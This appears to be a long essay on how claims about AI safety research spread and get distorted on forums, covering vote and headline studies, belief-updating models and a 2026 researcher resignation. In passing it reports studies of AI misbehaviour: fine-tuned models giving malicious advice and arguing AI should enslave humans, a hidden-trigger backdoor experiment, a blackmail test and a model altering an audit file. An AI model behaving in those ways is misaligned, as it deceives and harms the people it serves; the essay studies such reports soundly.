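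Knowledgeable people can't correct a claim if they have only a distorted version of it. In the experiment by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, workers who did well on a quiz about the topic kept more facts than the others when they summarised the original abstract, but had no significant advantage when they worked from someone else's summary. Jagiello and Hills found that people who reported knowing more about a subject changed their opinions less. Their messages about food additives were also less negative, but the link was not statistically significant for nuclear energy.

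Unlike anyone in these chains, an expert on a forum can correct a claim in front of everyone reading. The Hacker News users who pasted Anthropic's full description of the blackmail test did this, and they needed no special knowledge. Votes partly determine whether other readers see such a reply.

Forum readers may see the same result in five posts. If each writer read the paper, comparing the posts can expose a mistake or supply a condition that some of them left out. If all five writers worked from the same announcement, their posts will probably agree, and any condition the announcement left out will be missing from all of them.

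## How titles, votes and comments select claims on a forum

On Reddit and Hacker News, people usually post a claim about an AI result as a title with a link. Early votes determine how high the post ranks. Many people read only the title, and those who open the discussion see the highest-ranked comments first. A distorted version can therefore spread the most even if most of the people who wrote about the result were careful. Researchers have measured most of these steps for news and entertainment in general, but not for AI safety.

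### Titles and clicks

Two people might post the invented warehouse test under the titles "AI caught falsifying company records" and "Model altered an audit file in 12 of 100 staged runs". The best evidence on how such wording affects readers comes from Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, which randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, covering about 205 million headline views. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent.

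Those are relative changes, and the average click rate was only 1.39 percent. At that rate, a headline gets 139 clicks from 10,000 views, and one more negative word would add about three. Changing the whole headline could matter far more. Upworthy tried four headlines on a story about a little girl and some cartoons, and the best drew two-thirds more clicks than the worst (1.10 percent against 0.66).

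Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words linked to fear would attract clicks, but such words slightly reduced them. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share in public than when they decide what to read in private. The results give reason to doubt that the most frightening title about AI always gets the most clicks. Clicking takes readers to an article that may supply the conditions missing from the title, so a misleading title does more damage when people endorse it without clicking.

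### Voting and sharing without reading

For *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) used a browser extension to record everything that 309 volunteers did on Reddit for a year, starting in August 2015. The volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, 73 percent of them without first opening the content or the comments.

That figure describes votes, so a few very active users could account for much of it. Among the volunteers who voted, 31 percent looked at the article first less than a fifth of the time, while 17 percent did so at least four-fifths of the time. Some may have read the article elsewhere before voting. About half of the volunteers hardly ever voted, so a minority ranked the posts for everyone else, often based on the title.

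People share links in much the same way. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 and found that about 75 percent of forwarded links came from people who had not clicked on them. The share was higher for political content that was extreme or matched the user's own views. The researchers had data only from Facebook but think the findings probably extend to other platforms, according to Penn State, whose researchers led the study. If AI posts are similar, most people who vote for "AI caught falsifying company records" will do so without learning that the researchers staged the situation.

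### What one early vote does

A vote can influence later voters. In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly altered comment ratings on a news site they did not name. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that a comment with an artificial upvote was 32 percent more likely to get an upvote from the next person who saw it. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) added one vote to randomly chosen Reddit posts and comments and checked their scores four days later. The table shows how the extra vote changed the average final score.

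| Where the vote went | Size of experiment | Extra upvote | Extra downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site | 101,281 | +25% | No clear change |
| Reddit posts | 93,019 | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments | 96,486 | No clear change | −37% |

The sites' designs may explain some of the differences. The unnamed site listed comments by time, so an extra vote changed a comment's apparent popularity but not its position. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes that the votes changed some people's opinions rather than only attracting a different kind of voter. Some users added upvotes to offset an artificial downvote. On Reddit, votes also move posts and comments, and a long thread shows only 200 comments at first, so one downvote can push a comment out of sight.

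The 37 percent drop is uncertain because Glenski and Weninger give two different totals for their comment experiment, 128,316 and 96,486, and the three groups in the final data differ in size by far more than random assignment should produce. Comments may have dropped out of some groups more than others. If the effect is real, it could hurt a correction that annoys an early reader as easily as an exaggeration that a specialist downvotes.

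The effect of an early upvote may also depend on the subject. On the unnamed site, upvotes led to more upvotes in the sections on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in the section on information technology. An AI result might therefore gain more from an early upvote when people discuss it as politics than as technology, though neither experiment tested this.

### Luck and merit in the rankings

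Hacker News favours stories that win votes quickly. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula that the site used at the time, leaving aside penalties for certain kinds of story:

ranking score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

A two-hour-old story with 21 votes scores 20^0.8 ÷ 4^1.8, or about 0.91. An eight-hour-old story would need about 158 votes to match it. A post about a 319-page system card therefore has to get most of its votes before many people could have read the document.

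Luck also affects how many votes a story gets. Stoddard looked at stories that had exactly three votes when they entered the main ranking, within half an hour of submission. Their starting position depended on what else was popular at the time. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

Stoddard's study contains some of the best evidence in favour of voting. He used two weeks of data from 2014 to estimate how many votes each story would have received if all stories had had equal exposure, and he called this its quality. The correlation between quality and actual score was 0.80 on Hacker News and 0.54 on Reddit's r/worldnews (1 would be a perfect match). Among stories that got noticed, popularity mostly reflected what voters liked. But only about 1,500 of the 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News reached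 the main ranking, and the study had too little data to judge the rest. Because "quality" here means appeal to voters, a false but appealing title would also count as high quality.

A story that gets little attention when first posted can become popular when someone reposts it. On r/videos, 41 percent of the popular posts whose videos had over a million YouTube views had not become popular on the first attempt. Reposting can help good material that was unlucky the first time. It also lets people try a catchier title each time they post a research result.

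### Research papers on Reddit and 4chan

In *Understanding the Use of e-Prints on Reddit and 4chan's Politically Incorrect Board*, Yudhoatmojo, De Cristofaro and Blackburn (2023) studied what happens when forum users link to research. They searched for links to preprints, which are papers that researchers put online without waiting for peer review. The search covered Reddit posts and comments from 2005 to March 2021 and nearly five years of posts on /pol/, an almost unmoderated board on the anonymous site 4chan that attracts the far right.

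Reddit users had linked to 50,904 papers on arXiv, and /pol/ users to 427. The arXiv papers on Reddit were mainly about computer science and physics. The machine learning forum r/MachineLearning had more posts and comments with preprint links than any other, but the five Reddit posts with an arXiv link that drew the most comments were on other forums. Two were on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and the others were on r/technology, r/explainlikeimfive and r/science. Specialists may share most of the papers, but a paper's largest audience can be people who know much less about the subject.

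The researchers also used a language model to compare the text of each discussion with the paper it linked to. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Reddit discussions of arXiv papers had an average similarity of 0.12 to the abstract and 0.08 to the full text. The researchers suggest that either the paper was a small part of the discussion or people had not read past the abstract. An accurate explanation in everyday words would also score low, so the scores do not measure distortion.

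Four threads that the researchers chose by hand show some of the ways in which people use papers in arguments:

- Moderators of r/The_Donald cited a study of memes to argue that the rest of Reddit was 50 percent more racist than their forum. Yudhoatmojo and colleagues read the study and found that it described racist memes as pervasive in fringe communities such as r/The_Donald, which was also the most efficient at spreading memes elsewhere.
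- In January 2020, a /pol/ user took an early estimate that each person with COVID-19 infected 5.47 others as a reason to cancel all flights. Someone replied with an official Chinese estimate of 2.5 to 2.9, but another user still advised people to gather weapons and food.
- A /pol/ user cited a study of how 28 psychological findings varied across samples and settings as proof that most classic experiments fail when repeated, without explaining what the study had tested.
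- On r/science, users rejected a pseudoscientific physics paper that someone had posted in reply to a news story.

In the first and third cases, people used research to dismiss something, and in the second they used it to raise alarm. The fourth was a limited success. One user explained that the paper's vague abstract and missing introduction were a clue not to read it. Such shortcuts work well against obvious nonsense, but they would not catch a respectable AI paper with a misleading title. The researchers picked the threads as illustrations, so the four cases cannot show how common misuse or correction is.

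### What researchers have studied on AI forums

Few studies examine AI forums, and most of those record what people discuss, not whether they describe research correctly. *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* (Yang, Han and Diesner, 2025) maps subjects and patterns of interaction in 26 Reddit forums from 2005 to early 2023. Zhu and colleagues studied personal accounts of risk on r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction.

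The cleaned dataset in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) contains 9,111 posts about generative AI from r/singularity, a forum about rapid technological change, but only 203 from r/ControlProblem, which is about keeping advanced AI under control. These counts give a rough idea of the forums' relative sizes, though the search relied on company and product names and may have missed more theoretical posts. Even so, a Reddit user seems much more likely to come across a safety claim on a general AI forum than on one devoted to safety.

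*What does Reddit actually talk about when it discusses AI* sorted 6,374 posts from early 2026 into 23 groups, the largest with about 10 percent of the posts. The most negative groups dealt with job losses, AI-generated spam, misuse in schools, harm to creative work and broken trust in particular AI companies, rather than human extinction. The search terms included "AI replace jobs", which would tend to bring in worried posts about work. The finding about tone is still a good reason not to treat anxiety about AI on Reddit as a response to safety research.

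*From Paperclips to Bombs*, which describes LessWrong as having had little academic attention, examined 884 of the forum's posts on AI risk from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The share about present-day dangers, such as criminals misusing chatbots, rose from 28.5 to 39.5 percent. The rest dealt with more theoretical dangers, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Software sorted the posts, and its labels matched those of human readers on 85 percent of a sample of 40. The shift suggests that the forum's users responded to what AI systems could do, although it does not show that they described those abilities accurately.

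LessWrong also gives stronger votes to users whose earlier contributions earned more approval, and its moderators check everyone's first contribution. Stronger votes make it easier for knowledgeable regulars to promote a correction, but also to bury a sound objection from an outsider. None of the voting experiments took place on a site with such rules.

### One finding on Hacker News and LessWrong

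In early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned models, or trained them further on a narrow set of examples, to write insecure code without warning the user. One model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and arguing that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security.

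This condition matters because it suggests that the models were not simply learning bad code. It is also easy to state. In the published reviews of the journal version, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a referee explained the finding in one sentence and in the next added that the effect does not appear when users ask for insecure code.

*Emergent Misalignment* appeared on Hacker News at least three times within five months. The first thread received 179 points and about 100 comments. The person who posted it kept the paper's own title without exaggerating it, and that title says only that narrow fine-tuning "can" produce broadly misaligned models. In a copy of the thread, the first commenter listed calls the work more important than its title implies, names two of the models, notes that the bad behaviour appeared often but not always, and distinguishes exploitable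 code from ordinary buggy code.

The same comment wrongly claims that the models misbehaved more broadly only when given a "trigger" related to the harmful code. That was true of a separate experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to misbehave only after a hidden signal. In the main experiment, the models misbehaved without any such signal. Readers who relied on this generally careful and enthusiastic summary would have thought the problem easier to contain than it was.

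The third post of *Emergent Misalignment*, by martythemaniak, also used the paper's title and received 103 points. Two early replies gave readers a way to check the claim. One linked to the previous discussions, and the other to a follow-up study of what caused the effect. Two other comments, which appear first in another copy of the thread, were less helpful. One user reasoned that if a model misbehaves, someone probably trained it to write malicious code. This gets the logic backwards, since many other things could make a model misbehave. The other user claimed to have found an effect that explained the result and described their own experiment on how models remember facts.

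In a LessWrong thread on a follow-up paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a commenter quoted the paper's definition of the effect, under which narrow training makes models "broadly misaligned", and argued that the evidence did not fit it. The commenter thought the bad behaviour had crossed from one topic to another only within a fairly narrow kind of task, answering open-ended requests for advice. A reply treated this as a question of what "broad" means. The objection may be too strict, but other readers could check it against the paper. It also challenged the word "broadly", which the Hacker News titles had repeated unchanged.

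A few comments on related papers cannot establish how each community usually behaves, but they show that discussion under an accurate title can still misrepresent a paper, and that commenters with technical knowledge can still make mistakes. The nearest comparison on Reddit is the r/science thread about the physics paper, where users judged the paper by its appearance, while the LessWrong commenter argued from its wording.

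### Whether forums correct errors or reward striking claims

People who trust forums to correct errors point out that specialists often answer there for free, and that other users can paste in a condition that was left out, as they did with the blackmail test. Votes on comments are probably better informed than votes on posts, since a comment's full text is on the page. The volunteers in the study by Glenski and colleagues cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts.

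However, a reader can judge a comment's tone and logic without being able to tell whether it describes a paper correctly. Nothing in the comment with the "trigger" mistake, for example, would make a reader suspicious. Checking is much easier when a commenter quotes the relevant passage, but even then people may not change their minds. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, users marked only about 1 percent of 5.8 million replies as having changed someone's view, according to *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022). That figure leaves out readers who didn't comment, and many of the replies were probably not attempts to persuade.

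Critics who think forums reward the most striking version of a claim have stronger evidence about titles than about comments. People often vote on a title without opening anything, and the volunteers on Reddit rarely looked at the comments before voting. A misleading title can therefore keep gaining votes even when the top comment corrects it well. Those who open the discussion may be better informed than they would be by a news story, but the larger number who scroll past see only the refuted claim.

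## How repetition and trust turn reports into belief

Someone who sees the same AI claim in ten forum posts has to decide how much to believe it, usually without opening the paper behind it. That should depend on how much independent evidence the posts contain and how reliable their writers are. Readers can misjudge both, and a group can reach a wrong conclusion even when each member reasons sensibly. The evidence on this comes from mathematical models, experiments about topics such as taxes and cough remedies, and only a few surveys of views on AI.

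### Ten posts about one paper

Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical account of how evidence should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model hides its mistakes, or odds of 1 to 9. The reader then sees a post about a paper that found the model doing so, and judges that such a post is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent.

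Nine more posts about the same paper then appear. If the reader treats each one as an independent report, the odds triple every time.

| Posts counted as independent | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 99.98% |

The right figure after ten posts is still about 25 percent, because the posts after the first are about as likely to appear whether the paper is right or wrong, and a mistake in the paper affects all ten. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who looks through identical copies of a newspaper and grows more confident with each one. Double counting can strengthen a dismissal just as easily, as when ten commenters repeat one person's guess that a company faked a test.

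Extra posts still make it less likely that the first writer invented the paper, and a writer who opens the system card and confirms the test conditions adds real evidence. Nguyen also accepts that agreement can count as evidence when people share a source, provided they had good reasons to choose it. Most scientists have not analysed the climate data themselves, but they have good reasons to trust the specialists who have. If ten researchers each pick the same AI paper out of hundreds, their choice is some evidence of its quality, unlike reposts from ten accounts that share every company announcement.

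People can also give too much weight to agreement among writers who never copied one another. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses trusted peers because they believe in it too, which guarantees that they will agree about the diet. Likewise, someone who follows fifty accounts because they all fear AI, or because they all mock that fear, should not treat their agreement as extra evidence.

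### Whether people notice a shared source

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people make this mistake. In each of five experiments, 240 Americans read short invented texts and rated their confidence in a conclusion from 0 to 100. A third of them read four texts in favour, each citing a different source, and one against. Another third read the same mix, but all four favourable texts cited the same source. The rest read only one text on each side. The table shows how much more confident the first two groups were than the third.

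| Subject | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 points | +13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, after recalling the sources | +14 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, among people who had called separate sources more believable | +20 | +14 |
| A bear on a school campus | +23 | +4 |

In the first four rows, one source cited four times was nearly as convincing as four separate sources, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants were good at identifying which sources they had read, so inattention does not explain this. In the experiment behind the fourth row, half the participants had said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable, but even they were not clearly more convinced by them.

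But people may still partly discount reports that share a source. The boost from a single source was a little smaller every time, and the fourth row compares only about 40 people per group, too few to detect a modest difference. When Yousif and colleagues removed the most extreme ratings from the experiment in which people first recalled the sources, they found a partial discount, and they found it again when they repeated the experiment.

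Some participants may also have had a sensible reason for their ratings. Four journalists might all consult the same economist because that economist is the best one to ask. The student essays were meant to rule out this explanation, since students can't verify an economic forecast, but even students might have picked the most persuasive source. According to Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*, the psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai later found that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources used their evidence.

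The bear experiment suggests that readers are likely to do better when a claim describes a specific event that someone observed. If only one student saw the bear, four articles quoting that student are obviously reporting one sighting. "The model altered a file in 12 of 100 runs" is similar, because one team watched it happen. "AI will escape human control" is more like the economic forecast, so repetition may inflate belief in broad predictions about AI more than belief in particular results. Nobody has tested this on AI claims, but Yousif and colleagues cite a real case of many reports relying on one source. In a study of blogs that deny climate change, more than 80 percent relied on a single self-described polar bear expert who had done no relevant research.

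A single persistent writer can have a similar effect. Science Update's *Opinion Repetition* (2007) reports that when people judge how popular an opinion is, hearing one person repeat it influences them almost as much as hearing it from several people. The finding is about judgments of popularity rather than truth, but forum users often treat popularity as evidence that a claim is true.

### Why well-connected people gain influence

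Double counting also changes whose information matters most to a group. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, define persuasion bias as the failure to account for repetition in what one hears. In their model, everyone starts with some private information about an unknown number. In each round, people average their latest estimate with those of the people they listen to, treating every estimate as new even though it may contain information they have already counted.

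In *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) consider a group of four people who all start with equally good information. Each person should therefore have 25 percent of the influence on the group's final estimate.

| Person | Listens to | Listeners | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dan | Ben, Cara, Dan | 38% |
| Ben | Ana, Cara | Cara | 7% |
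| Cara | Ana, Ben, Dan | Ben, Dan | 19% |
| Dan | Ana, Cara | Ana, Cara | 36% |

Cara and Dan have two listeners each, but Dan has almost twice the influence because Ana listens to Dan and everyone listens to Ana. Suppose the four are estimating the chance that a model will misbehave. One starts at 60 percent and the others at 20. Weighting everyone equally would give an average of 30 percent. The group ends up near 35 percent if Ana starts at 60, and near 23 percent if Ben does. On a forum, a little-known account could shape opinion about AI in the same way if one very popular account reads it.

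To test the prediction, Brandts and colleagues put 64 students in Barcelona into groups with this pattern of links. Each student received a rough clue to a hidden number, exchanged estimates for 16 rounds and earned money for accuracy. The four positions ended up with about 36, 7, 22 and 34 percent of the influence, very close to the prediction, but unlike forum users, the students could always see a diagram of who listened to whom. The groups' estimates moved closer together but never became identical.

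An earlier experiment by Luca Corazzini and colleagues, with a different pattern of links, found that people also gain influence by listening to many others. When Brandts and colleagues repeated it with 76 students, their results again fitted persuasion bias better. Because the two laboratories got different results from the same network, the exact percentages are less certain than the general finding that position in a network affects influence. If everyone speaks and listens to the same number of people, as in one of the other networks the students used, the errors cancel and all four people have equal influence.

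### Why the same report can raise and lower trust

Readers also have to guess how reliable a writer is, and the claim itself provides a clue. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random.

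A reader might think there is a 50 percent chance that a source is reliable, meaning always right, and a 50 percent chance that it guesses at random. The source would then report a claim 75 percent of the time if the claim is true and 25 percent of the time if it is false. This is the same three-to-one ratio as in the earlier example, so a report again raises the reader's belief in the claim from 10 percent to 25 percent. But it also lowers the reader's trust in the source from 50 percent to 17 percent, because a claim this surprising is more likely to come from a source that guesses than from a reliable one.

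A second reader trusts the source equally but was already 90 percent sure of the claim. After reading the report, this reader is 96 percent sure, and their trust in the source rises from 50 to 64 percent. The source then publishes an unrelated result that both readers consider as likely to be true as false. The first reader's belief in it rises only to 58 percent, while the second's rises to 82 percent. Both readers have reasoned correctly, but one honest report has led them to judge everything else the source publishes differently. *Change my view PSA* argues more generally that two fully rational people can update on identical data and move further apart because they hold different background beliefs, for example about which sources are reliable.

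People trust a speaker more after an expected claim and less after a surprising one, though the evidence is uneven. Collins and colleagues told participants that a person with a certain occupation or background had made an expected claim (that someone with a bad cough should drink plenty) or a surprising one (that they should take valium). Among 131 people, mostly recruited through a Swedish university, surprising claims lowered the speaker's rated reliability by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and expected claims raised it by about half a point. A repeat with 79 people online confirmed the rise but was inconclusive about the fall.

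The same research found that people believed a claim less once they learned that an untrustworthy speaker had made it. They took the speaker's word as evidence for the opposite, which the coin-flipping model cannot explain. If some readers see AI companies as untrustworthy, a company's warning about its own model could make them less worried.

### When distrust splits a group for good

The calculation above concerns two readers and one source. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) asked what happens when everyone in a community is both. Their motivating example was the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which two camps of doctors disagree about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics. Both camps want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each discounts the other's evidence.

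In their model, agents choose between an old option that works half the time and a new one that works either slightly more or slightly less often. The new one is in fact better, but nobody knows this at first. Each agent has a belief between 0 and 1 that the new option is better. Those at 0.5 or above try it several times per round and share the results with everyone, while the rest stick to the old option and learn nothing new from it. Agents accept their own results in full but doubt other people's according to how far apart their beliefs are:

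new belief = c × (belief if the results are real) + (1 − c) × (belief if they are not)

c = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

Here c is the agent's confidence that the reported results are real, and p is the probability the agent would have given those results before hearing them. d is the distance between the two agents' beliefs, and m sets how quickly distrust grows with that distance. Once d × m reaches 1, c equals p and the agents ignore each other's reports. If p is 0.75 and m is 2, c is 1 when the agents agree, 0.875 when d is 0.25, and 0.75 when d is 0.5 or more.

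A group can split permanently only if m is greater than 1. When m is exactly 1, even strong opponents influence each other a little, so everyone eventually agrees, though this takes two or three times as long as it would without distrust. When m is 1.1, an agent whose belief is at 0.04 ignores one at 0.99. The split becomes permanent once every agent is either convinced (above 0.99) or at 0.5 or below and too far from the convinced agents to listen to them.

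Small differences in confidence can grow into such a split. In one example, an agent whose confidence in the new option is 0.6 gets good results from it and moves to 0.88. Another agent, at 0.3, sees the same results but partly discounts them and moves only to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so the second agent will discount the next results more heavily.

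Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the simulations ended in a split, 40 percent in agreement on the truth and 10 percent in agreement on the wrong answer. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings, and a single holdout counts as a split. More importantly, groups split even though every agent was honest and saw all the evidence. In another version, agents treated results from those whose beliefs were far from their own as evidence for the opposite conclusion, much as people did with the untrustworthy speakers in the cough experiment. The two sides then moved to opposite extremes, and more agents usually ended up wrong.

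The model leaves out dishonest sources, such as the research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954 to mislead people about smoking, so it does not imply that people should trust everyone equally. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most others', rather than sources whose beliefs differ from one's own. They also suggest that a neutral group review the evidence, because each camp's views are closer to the middle than to its opponents' views.

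The two clusters of AI experts that Field found look like a split of this kind, but the survey does not show that distrust caused them. The model probably fits some AI questions better than others, because splits are less common in it when the evidence is strong. Anyone with access to an AI system can test a prompt injection attack by rerunning it, but nobody can run repeated trials of losing control of AI, so the two sides have much less evidence that could bring them to agree about that risk.

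Disagreement on one question may also spread to others. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to several questions at once to study how unrelated beliefs come to correlate. In a different model, DeMarzo and colleagues similarly find that persuasion bias tends to line up opinions on many issues along a single left-right scale. Someone's view of whether models scheme could then predict their view of data centres, even though evidence about one has little bearing on the other.

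### Bubbles, echo chambers and AI communities

Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, terms people often use interchangeably for groups that hold one-sided views. In an epistemic bubble, members do not hear relevant outside voices, perhaps only because they get their news from friends who think alike. In an echo chamber, members may hear outsiders often but have learned to distrust them. Members must share certain core beliefs to belong, including beliefs about why outsiders are unreliable or dishonest.

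New information can correct a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. In 2016 a man with a rifle entered a Washington pizza restaurant to investigate an online theory that it held child slaves. He found none and surrendered. Members of the forum behind the theory decided that he was a paid actor, and so treated the best evidence against the theory as evidence for it. Nguyen points out that such reasoning is double counting in reverse, because it treats independent witnesses as a single source. Someone who regards all AI safety research as one marketing campaign would likewise count matching results from a company, a government institute and a university as coming from one source.

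There is some evidence of bubbles around AI. Most of the researchers Field surveyed knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, which suggests that safety arguments had not reached them. But Field's short text on AI risk changed fewer minds than it should have if the researchers were simply in a bubble. The text may have been too short, or the researchers may have had good objections to it.

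The AI safety community has some features of both a bubble and an echo chamber. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that the ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues found jargon, reliance on reputation, close-knit networks and a relatively small group with outsized influence on policy. Jargon and reputation matter in nearly every technical field, however, and the community would be an echo chamber only if its members also dismissed critics for being outsiders. The ethnography's warning that members may come to think alike fits a bubble better.

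Some arguments on both sides do explain away opponents' views, as an echo chamber does. Speakers in *Why They Disagree* accuse their opponents of denial or status anxiety, and two attribute fear of AI to fiction and culture. A listener who accepts one of these explanations will see further disagreement as confirming it, so that a new warning seems to show how much films have frightened people, and a new objection seems to show that sceptics are in denial. However, no more than six speakers made any one of these arguments, and an argument about motives can be correct.

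So parts of the AI debate resemble bubbles, but the case for echo chambers is much weaker. Anyone can join Reddit's AI forums without professing a belief, and users of Hacker News and LessWrong have corrected claims that suited their own side. Researchers could test for echo chambers by showing members of a community the same result, attributed to a trusted insider and to a distrusted outsider, and comparing how much they believe it. This would work better than counting which websites people visit, which could not settle the question because members of an echo chamber may read their opponents every day.

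### A talk at Harvard in March 2026

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured how people with different amounts of background changed their views after hearing the case for AI risk directly. They surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

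Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the typical change because people chose from seven ranges and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer.

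| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

It makes sense that newcomers moved most, since people who already knew the arguments had no reason to count them again. But if the arguments had a lasting effect of this size, the more familiar groups should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they did not. The effect may fade, or people who read further may also find good objections. The figure for experts comes from only two people, so it is not evidence that expertise makes people less worried.

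Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the audience, people whose risk estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern with unsound arguments, and some people may have given the answers they thought were expected. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker whose effect it measured.

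The more serious problem is self-selection. The audience chose to attend a talk about a book whose title predicts everyone's death, and their median estimate of the risk, assuming unimpeded development, was already 50 percent beforehand. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question without that assumption was 5 percent. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The newcomers who changed their views were therefore people willing to listen to Soares for an hour, and the survey cannot show how persuasive he would have been to people who distrusted him from the start.

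## Why warnings are dismissed as marketing or ridiculed

Readers who distrust a warning about AI rarely start with the evidence. They more often ask who is speaking, what the speaker stands to gain and whether the speaker has been wrong before, which is quicker and can be sensible. In September 2026, people asked all three questions about one warning within a few weeks, although the person who gave it announced no new safety result.

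### The resignation thread

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

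The announcement had more than 115 million views on 9 September, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). By 13 September it had 169 million views and 790,000 likes, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so these figures don't show how many people saw or read the announcement. It still drew far more views than two earlier resignations that Lichtenberg (2026) compares it with in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

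Coxon's former colleagues then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. paddo thinks these replies explain the thread's reach. They may have helped, but so may the Hugging Face break-in only weeks earlier and a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support ways of pacing development.

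Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* highlighted its warning that swarms of rogue AI agents could take control of the internet, possibly within six months. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo points out that the essay rules out halting model training, and concludes that Amodei accepted the diagnosis but "prescribed the opposite". That conclusion goes too far because, although a pace that a company sets for itself is much weaker than a ban, Coxon had welcomed pacing agreements too.

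Politicians in the US and Britain responded within two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty. Others were unimpressed. The headline of *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) criticizes Coxon for not telling people what to do about it. That is fair if "people" means ordinary people, since the thread directly appeals only to researchers at the companies, but the thread does propose policies.

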